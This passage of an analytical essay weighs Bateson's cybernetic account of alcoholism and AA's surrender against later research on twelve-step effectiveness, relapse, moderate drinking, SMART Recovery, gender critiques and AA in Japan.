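The alcoholism essay calls the drinker's change a religious conversion. The change could also be read as a move to a higher level of learning, which Bateson calls Learning III, though the essay never mentions it. He discusses Learning III in a section he added, also in 1971, to "The Logical Categories of Learning and Communication", a paper he wrote in 1964. Learning III is a change in the premises acquired through Learning II. Bateson writes that something of the sort is said to occur in "psychotherapy, religious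 conversion, and in other sequences" where a person's character is profoundly reorganised. He thinks that contradictions among a person's premises drive them to this level, much as a double bind would.

In the 1971 section, Bateson cautions that a person may exchange one deep premise for another without becoming any freer to change such premises. He compares this to experiments in which an animal learns to choose one signal over another and the experimenter then reverses their meanings. The animal may learn each new rule from scratch. It has learned something about reversal itself only if it gets faster with successive reversals. Bateson calls such an exchange of premises "mere replacement" and says that even this is "no mean feat" for a therapist to achieve.

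AA's recovered alcoholic looks more like a case of replacement than of Learning III. Bateson says that even a game of tennis or chess may be dangerous for such a person, because a small rivalry could set off the old symmetrical premise. Someone with the flexibility of Learning III should be able to play chess safely. The recovered alcoholic also keeps calling himself an alcoholic for life, whereas Bateson expects the self to take on "a sort of irrelevance" in a person who reaches Learning III. In a survey of AA members that Srivastava and Gold cite, most of those who reported spiritual experiences said their awakening came over time as they worked through the steps. This does not rule out Learning III, because Bateson nowhere requires it to be sudden.

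The two texts are also inconsistent about truth. In "The Logical Categories", Bateson compares a premise of Learning II to a picture seen in an inkblot, which is neither correct nor incorrect. Such premises survive failure, as a magician's belief in magic survives a spell that does not work. This would explain why so many relapses leave the alcoholic's pride intact. But if pride is such a premise, it is hard to see how giving it up could correct an error, as the alcoholism essay requires. Perhaps one can separate the habit of treating life as a contest, which is a way of seeing, from the belief that the will can command the whole person, which may be false, but Bateson does not draw this distinction.

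### AA's Power and its prayers

The alcoholic who gives up the contest needs a different relationship with what defeated him. AA offers him a Power greater than himself, which Bateson identifies with the larger system that the self is part of. A part cannot compete with its whole, so the relationship has to be complementary. The relationship also differs from person to person because a system looks different from each place within it, which is how Bateson explains AA's phrase "God as you understand him". He holds that the first two steps together identify the addiction as a manifestation of this Power, so the drinker was fighting the same thing that can now restore him.

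In Bateson's reading, the Power neither rewards nor punishes, but people who resist it bring disaster on themselves. He believes that the idea of unilateral control is foreign to AA. He describes AA's God as subject to "systemic determinism", much as its central office cannot command the local groups. Many members probably believe in a more active Power. Step Two refers to a Power that "could restore us to sanity", which most people would take to mean that it does something for them.

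The theory also gives little guidance about which larger system to trust. A crowd of drinking companions and an oppressive state are both larger systems. Bateson claims only that it is an error for a person to see their relation to the largest system that concerns them as competitive. But the alcoholic deals every day with smaller systems, such as his AA group, and belonging to one does not make it good for him.

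Bateson finds the same relation of part to whole in AA's anonymity. Wilson had once been tempted to use his membership for publicity. He came to think that seeking attention would endanger the member spiritually and could destroy AA if it drew the fellowship into politics. He called anonymity "the greatest symbol of self-sacrifice that we know". For Bateson, a member who stays anonymous also acknowledges that he is part of something larger.

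Prayer has a similar effect. Someone who sincerely asks for humility is being humble by asking, so "God cannot but grant the request". The argument works only for qualities that a person exercises by praying, so it would not apply to a prayer for a job.

In the Serenity Prayer, the speaker asks God for serenity to accept what one cannot change, courage to change what one can, and wisdom to know the difference. Bateson regards the prayer as the converse of a double bind, which leads its victim to conclude that there are no alternatives. The prayer presents two, acceptance and change. Bateson compares it to the experience of John Perceval, who wrote an account of his psychosis in the 1830s. Perceval's voices at first bullied him with contradictory commands, and he began to recover when they offered him clearly defined choices. One patient's recollection is weak evidence that clear choices help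 people recover, since Perceval's recovery may have caused the change in his voices.

According to the fact-checker Mikkelson, an AA member noticed the prayer in a New York newspaper in 1941, and Wilson had it printed on cards to go out with all of AA's mail. Bateson calls its author unknown, but there is now a good case that the American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr wrote it. Fred Shapiro, a Yale librarian who had publicly doubted Niebuhr's authorship in 2008, explained why he had changed his mind in Religion News Service's *How I discovered I was wrong* (2014). Winnifred Wygal, a YWCA official who had studied with Niebuhr, noted in her diary on 31 October 1932 that "R.N." had praised the man with serenity to accept what he cannot help and courage to change what he must. She printed a full version in March 1933 without naming an author, and in 1940 she credited it to Niebuhr.

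The diary entry lacks the request for wisdom, the part that matters most to Bateson because it separates the two alternatives. Niebuhr may have included the request on another occasion, or Wygal may have added it. Shapiro (2021) wrote in *Serenity Prayer Query* that "some very intricate mysteries" remained about the prayer's origin.

### Why some drinkers and not others

Bateson limits his claims at the end of the essay. He allows that his account may not fit other kinds of alcoholic or other cultures, and he denies that AA's way is the only correct way to live or that its theology is the only one that fits cybernetics. He does not want all human relationships to be complementary, and hopes they will "always be complex". But he insists that the non-alcoholic world, which habitually sets man against nature and nation against nation, could learn from AA.

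Since nobody has unilateral control, the theory still has to explain why one man drinks himself to ruin while his brother, who grew up with the same Western idea of the self, drinks moderately. Bateson addresses this in a one-sentence footnote to his remark that being "part of" a larger system means something different for each person. He writes that this diversity "in styles of integration" could account for why some people become alcoholics and others do not. He does not describe any of the styles or say how to recognise one before a person starts drinking.

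## 1972 to 2026: how the theory fares against later evidence

Bateson assumed that AA worked and built a theory to explain why. In the best test available to him, published in 1967 by Keith Ditman and colleagues, a court randomly assigned about 300 people convicted of drunkenness to AA, a clinic or no treatment. Police rearrested a larger share of the AA group than of the untreated group. But the AA group had no choice about attending, and Tiebout would have expected them to comply rather than surrender.

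### Whether AA works

Later trials mostly studied people who had agreed to take part. Kelly, Humphreys and Ferri's systematic review for Cochrane, *Alcoholics Anonymous and other 12-step programs for alcohol use disorder* (2020), covered 27 studies with 10,565 participants. (Alcohol use disorder is the current diagnosis for what Bateson called alcoholism.) The review's main result comes from two randomised trials with 1,936 participants. Both compared counselling that steers patients towards AA with alternatives such as cognitive behavioural therapy, which trains patients to handle the thoughts and situations that lead them to drink. The AA counselling was mostly Twelve-Step Facilitation, in which a therapist follows a manual. After 12 months, patients steered towards AA were 1.21 times as likely to have been continuously abstinent (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.42). The advantage remained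 at 24 and 36 months.

In *Are Alcoholics Anonymous and Other 12-step Programs Effective for Alcohol Use Disorder?*, the physician Richard Saitz gives the underlying abstinence rates as 42% for these patients and 35% for the others. That is about one extra abstinent person for every 14 treated. He also objects that the trials tested professional therapy that encouraged AA attendance, "not AA itself", and that many of the studies had a substantial risk of bias. The Cochrane reviewers themselves rated the risk of selection bias as high in 11 of the 27 studies and unclear in three more. HMP Global Learning Network notes that the reviewers did not compare the twelve-step approach with medication.

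On other measures, the reviewers found no clear difference at 12 months between this approach and other treatments, either in the share of days without alcohol or in the number of drinks on a drinking day. This is roughly what one would expect from a programme in which the goal is total abstinence and a single drink counts as a failure. Bateson's claim that AA had the only outstanding record of success therefore looks too strong. AA probably helps, and it is free, but other treatments come close, so his theory has less success to explain than he thought.

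### How AA works

A treatment can work for reasons its founders did not suspect. Researchers look for those reasons using mediation analysis. They check whether people who attend more meetings change in some respect, such as their choice of friends, and whether that change statistically accounts for their drinking less.

John Kelly, who led the Cochrane review, published one of the most thorough of these analyses with colleagues in 2012. They used Project MATCH, the larger of the two trials behind the Cochrane result, which had 952 outpatients and 774 patients who had just finished more intensive treatment. They compared AA attendance in the first three months with changes in the patients by month nine and drinking by month fifteen. AA helped the outpatients mainly by changing their social circle and making them more confident about staying sober in company. Both changes also mattered for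 the patients who had finished intensive treatment, who were more severely affected, but so did becoming more spiritual and having less low mood. Together the changes accounted for about half of the link between AA and drinking.

This gives Bateson's theory some support, because his own patients were in hospital and spirituality mattered among the people most like them. Even for these people, though, it was only one of several changes. Kelly (2017), in *Is Alcoholics Anonymous religious, spiritual, neither?*, compared AA's own theory with 25 years of such research and concluded that AA's benefits come mostly through social, cognitive and emotional changes. The role of social changes is not settled either. In *Young Adults, Social Networks, and Addiction Recovery* (2014), having fewer risky friends predicted less drinking and drug use, but attending twelve-step meetings did not predict having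 fewer risky friends.

Part of the difficulty is that the questionnaires separate belonging to a group from relying on a higher Power. Bateson saw both as ways of being part of something larger, so a change of social circle could itself be the change he had in mind. The Gambling Clinic's *Alcoholics Anonymous May Foster Relational Spirituality That Supports Abstinence Goals* (2026) similarly suggests that community and spirituality in AA may be a single "relational spirituality". The religious studies scholar Wendy Dossett replied to Kelly's review in *A daily reprieve contingent on the maintenance of our spiritual condition*, arguing that spirituality includes practices as well as beliefs, and that clinicians and AA members may be describing the same practices in different words. For example, a member who takes a nightly moral inventory is also monitoring his own behaviour, as a cognitive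 therapist might advise. But this defence makes Bateson's theory less specific, because if making new friends counts as joining a larger system, the theory fits almost any treatment that involves other people.

The growth in confidence fits Bateson's theory less well. Researchers measure it by asking people how sure they are that they would not drink in situations such as being at a party or feeling low. A person who has surrendered should presumably have less faith in his own power, yet AA members gain confidence, and those who gain it drink less. *The Role of Mutual-Help Groups in Extending the Framework of Treatment* (2011) describes a similar result from Double Trouble in Recovery, a twelve-step fellowship for people with both an addiction and a mental illness. Members' internal locus of control, roughly their sense that what happens to them depends on what they do, mediated the link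 between membership and abstinence.

A defender of Bateson can answer that the confidence comes from belonging. A member may be sure of getting through a party because he can ring another member from the car park, and the question about parties does not distinguish this from faith in his own will. Researchers could ask members how sure they are that they could have one drink and stop. A member who has surrendered should doubt it, unlike one who still believes in his own mastery. They could also follow members who move somewhere without meetings, since confidence that depends on the group should fall after the move.

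A study of pathological narcissism in AA members counted against Bateson's theory. Researchers interviewed 130 people who were new to AA and followed up three, six and nine months later. The newcomers scored well above the general population on narcissism, as Bateson and Tiebout would have expected. But their scores stayed high, were unrelated to how many meetings they attended, and did not predict their drinking, although attendance did predict more abstinence. Narcissism is broader than the compulsion to prove "I can", so members might lose the compulsion while remaining self-centred. Still, supporting the claim that AA works by reducing pride would now require a measure of pride that changes when members recover.

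*Evaluating Impulsivity as a Mechanism of Behaviour Change for 12-step Engagement* (2025) is less of a problem for Bateson's theory. It followed people in Ontario and Boston for six weeks after they tried to stop drinking. Those who attended twelve-step meetings drank much less, but reduced impulsivity did not explain why. If AA worked by strengthening its members' self-control, one might expect their impulsivity to fall.

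Few researchers have tried to measure surrender directly. Sease, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of State of Surrender*, gave an eight-item scale to 123 residents of a six-month drug programme for people involved with the legal system. The items included "I have stopped resisting and released control". Surrender scores correlated with feeling supported by other residents (0.54) and with finding meaning in life (0.42).

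The programme taught cognitive and behavioural skills rather than the Twelve Steps, and only 14 participants named alcohol as their main problem. Sease and colleagues questioned everyone once and did not measure later sobriety, so the results cannot show that surrender helps anyone stop drinking. People who had been in the programme longer scored lower on surrender (−0.28). That would fit Tiebout's account of compliance, but the programme may simply have taught people to take charge of their lives.

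### Overconfidence and relapse

Bateson's claim that success tempts the drinker into a riskier test has better support, mostly from research on smoking. In 2009 the psychologists Loran Nordgren, Frenk van Harreveld and Joop van der Pligt described a "restraint bias", a tendency to overestimate one's ability to resist an impulse. In one experiment they gave smokers a sham test and told them, at random, that they had high or low self-control. The smokers then watched the film *Coffee and Cigarettes* and could earn money by not smoking during it. The closer they chose to keep the cigarette, from another room to their own lips, the more they could earn. Those told they had high self-control chose to keep it closer, and 33% of them smoked, compared with 11% of those told they had low self-control. The researchers also followed people who had recently stopped smoking. Those most confident of their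 self-control put themselves in more tempting situations and were more likely to be smoking again four months later.

This supports the path from "I can" to temptation to failure. It also suggests how confidence can accompany both sobriety and relapse, since confidence about staying away from drink differs from confidence about being near it. But Nordgren and colleagues had a simpler explanation than pride, which is that people who are not craving something find it hard to imagine how strong the craving will be. That explanation doesn't require an opponent, and nothing in the experiment resembles an arms race.

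An older experiment bears on AA's belief that one drink sets off a physical craving, which Silkworth had attributed to an "allergy". In 1973 the psychologists Alan Marlatt, Barbara Demming and John Reid recruited 32 alcoholics who were still drinking and 32 social drinkers for what they described as a taste test. They told half of each group to expect vodka and tonic and the other half to expect plain tonic. Within each half, they served some people vodka and tonic and the rest only tonic. Everyone could drink as much as they liked while rating the drinks.

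| | Received vodka and tonic | Received tonic only |
|---|---|---|
| Expected vodka and tonic | Drank more | Drank more |
| Expected tonic only | Drank less | Drank less |

The alcoholics drank about twice as much when they expected vodka, and whether the drink actually contained any had no detectable effect. This result counts against Silkworth's allergy, at least for small amounts in a single session. It fits Bateson's theory better, since he located the problem in the drinker's premises rather than his chemistry. But it raises doubt about the slogan "Once an alcoholic, always an alcoholic." If beliefs govern how much a person drinks, someone who has learned that one drink inevitably leads to a binge may be more likely to binge after one. Marlatt later developed this idea in his work on relapse. The experiment does not test Bateson's claims about pride, because the participants were not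 trying to prove anything by drinking or abstaining.

Drinking nonalcoholic beer is a milder way of approaching temptation. Yokoyama, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Self‐help group participation, avoidance of nonalcoholic beer, and nonsmoking*, followed 198 men in Japan for a year after a three-month hospital programme. Of those who drank nonalcoholic beer, 15.3% stayed abstinent, against 51.2% of those who avoided it. Yokoyama and colleagues suggest that the taste and smell cause craving. Perhaps some of the men were also seeing how close they could come to drinking, but no one asked them why they bought the beer. Each questionnaire covered a month or two, so some men may have drunk alcohol before they drank the nonalcoholic beer.

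### Recovery without surrender

Bateson reasoned that strengthening an alcoholic's usual way of being sober could not cure him. Self-Management and Recovery Training (SMART) is a rough test of this claim, because it aims to teach people to manage themselves. Its meetings draw on cognitive behavioural therapy, have no spiritual element and accept members who want to drink less rather than stop.

*A comparison of recovery benefits associated with participation in SMART Recovery* (Kelly, Boorman and O'Connor, 2026) followed 361 people who were making a new attempt to recover and had chosen AA, SMART, both or neither. The table gives the share of people in remission and the average share of heavy drinking days.

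| Group | People | In remission at start | At 3 months | At 6 months | Heavy drinking days, start to 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 72 | 7% | 40% | 36% | 33% to 22% |
| SMART | 76 | 8% | 47% | 42% | 32% to 13% |
| Both | 51 | 8% | 41% | 45% | 23% to 15% |
| Neither | 162 | 4% | 27% | 40% | 36% to 16% |

People who went to neither fellowship improved more slowly, but their remission rate had caught up by six months. The comparison does not show that SMART is as good as AA, because people chose their own group. The AA members had been through detoxification four times on average, compared with about once for the SMART members, who were also richer and better educated. Bateson could say that SMART attracts people whose pride has not yet brought them to disaster. That may be true, but it would limit his theory to the more severe cases, and he would need a way to recognise those cases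 before the people recover.

Many people recover without organised help, and some of them keep drinking. In 2005 Deborah Dawson and colleagues reported on 4,422 American adults who had once been dependent on alcohol. In the year before the survey, 18.2% had abstained and 17.7% had drunk at low-risk levels without symptoms. Only about a quarter had ever had treatment. At a follow-up three years later, symptoms had returned in 27.2% of the low-risk drinkers and 7.3% of the abstainers.

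So AA is right that abstinence is safer, but wrong if it means that nobody who has been dependent can drink moderately again. For people who don't want to abstain, *Telehealth-Delivered Mindfulness-Based Intervention*, the plan for a 470-person trial, cites evidence that treatments aimed at drinking less reduce alcohol-related harm as much as treatments aimed at abstinence. AA defends its slogan by saying that people who return to moderate drinking were never real alcoholics, but this gives a drinker no way to know in advance whether the slogan applies to him.

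### Glanville's loop and the variety of responses

The cybernetician Ranulph Glanville gave Bateson's argument a tighter form. He heard it from an alcoholic at an AA meeting in Helsinki, and Glanville (2004), in *A (Cybernetic) Musing*, sets it out in five steps:

1. If I am addicted to something, then by definition I cannot control my use of it.
2. To get better, I must learn control.
3. To find out whether I have learned it, I must test myself by using the substance in a controlled way.
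4. Since I am addicted, I fail the test.
5. I go back to step 2.

The loop explains why a determined person can keep failing, and the explanation does not depend on pride or an imaginary opponent. Glanville regards the repeated attempts as a sign of courage rather than a weak mind. But steps 1 and 4 are true only by definition, and the drinker does not know whether he fits the definition until he has taken the test. Step 3 is also avoidable, because a person can show control over drinking by not drinking, and he then passes the test each day he stays sober. The loop rules out learning to drink moderately only for people who cannot do so.

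Glanville also has a more general argument, based on the law of requisite variety, which the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s. Variety is the number of different states something can be in. In the simplest version of the law, a regulator meets a number of possible disturbances and has a number of possible responses. If no single response gives the same result for two different disturbances, then:

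*number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses*

A regulator with two responses to eight disturbances cannot reduce the outcomes below four. It needs eight responses to hold them to one. Glanville then points out that variety grows fast. A board of 20 by 20 lights, each on or off, can show 2⁴⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10¹²⁰, and Ashby had estimated that nothing made of matter could process more than about 10¹⁰⁰ bits. Glanville concludes that many ordinary systems can be controlled only by crudely removing their choices, which he calls "Hitler control". A person can only give up trying to control the rest of the universe, and Glanville thinks this may make them more creative.

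The weakness is in the condition about responses. The air in a room has far more possible states than a board of lights, yet a thermostat with two states keeps the room warm, because only the temperature matters and the same response works for countless arrangements of molecules. Glanville himself says that a controller must model every "salient" aspect of a system, which implies that it can ignore the rest. Applied to drinking, the law suggests something different from what Glanville intended. A man who goes home whenever anyone offers him a drink can deal with eight kinds of temptation using one response, while a man who wants to drink moderately has to judge each occasion and each glass. Abstinence is therefore an easier control problem than moderation, which would help explain AA's results without showing that control is impossible.

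### Families, women and powerlessness

Family therapists used Bateson's ideas more practically. In *Cybernetic Patterns in Family Therapy*, Keeney treated the therapist as part of the same circuit as the family, and so unable to control it from outside. But Keeney also thought it was sometimes necessary to describe the family as if from outside, a more flexible position than Bateson's.

Claudia Bepko and Jo-Ann Krestan applied the theory to drinkers' families in *The Responsibility Trap* (1985). They described a complementary pattern in which one partner takes on too much responsibility and the other too little. A wife who rings her husband's employer to excuse his absence makes it easier for him to drink, and his drinking gives her more to do. They therefore worked with the over-responsible partner as well as the drinker, and encouraged her to stop doing what he could do for himself. Their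 account fills a gap in Bateson's essay, where the wife mainly provokes the drinker's pride.

Their work drew attention to how men and women learn different roles. Feminist writers went further, objecting that admitting powerlessness may suit a man used to command, but that a woman who has spent years deferring to others needs to gain power. Jean Kirkpatrick founded Women for Sobriety in the 1970s partly for this reason. In *Many Roads, One Journey* (1992), the psychologist Charlotte Davis Kasl replaced AA's first step with an affirmation that "we have the power to take charge of our lives".

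AA usually answers that the first step concerns only alcohol, so a woman can admit she is powerless over drink and still leave a violent husband. This is a fair reading of the first half of the step, but in the second half members admit that their lives had become unmanageable, and in later steps they list their defects and seek humility. Bateson has a better answer in his earlier work. If mixing symmetrical and complementary patterns steadies a relationship, someone stuck in submission needs more rivalry and self-assertion. Accepting this answer means conceding much of the objection, though, because surrender becomes the remedy for one kind of drinker rather than the correction of an error that everyone shares.

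The evidence gives the objection some support. Kelly and Bettina Hoeppner reanalysed Project MATCH in 2013 and found that men benefited from AA largely through confidence in social situations and fewer drinking companions. For women, confidence about staying sober when they felt low was more important. About three quarters of the patients in that trial were men, and Bateson describes only men. According to the Recovery Research Institute's *It works, but why does it work?*, preliminary research suggests that Women for Sobriety may be as effective as AA for those who choose it.

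### AA in Japan

Bateson expected addiction in other cultures to follow a different pattern because he traced the alcoholic's pride to Western ideas about the self. For *Analysis of the emotional experiences of Japanese Alcoholics Anonymous members*, Kihara and Kitaoka (2019) interviewed 36 men who had been sober for nearly 14 years on average, and sorted 470 passages from the interviews into themes. The men said they had put on a "false bravado" because they felt other people denied their existence. They pushed back, drank, and met with more denial. Recovery meant accepting their situation and their weakness, and they knew pride in their sobriety could lead them back to drink.

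Much of this sounds like Bateson's alcoholic, which seems to count against his expectation. But the men, like some of Bateson's own patients, had learned to describe themselves in AA, which Americans had brought to Japan. Unlike Bateson's alcoholic, they dwelt less on mastering themselves than on gaining other people's recognition, and they stressed their own effort and their families' help alongside a higher Power.

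A better test would compare AA with Danshukai, a Japanese fellowship that does not use spiritual language, does not promise anonymity and encourages wives to attend. If its members recover as often as AA's, then neither the Power nor the anonymity that Bateson admired is essential, though the group might still serve as the larger system. Yokoyama and colleagues found that 52.7% of the men who attended a self-help group stayed abstinent for a year, against 36.8% of those who did not. But they counted AA and Danshukai together, and the comparison probably overstates the benefit of both, because a man who drank in his first week out of hospital had little time to attend a meeting first.
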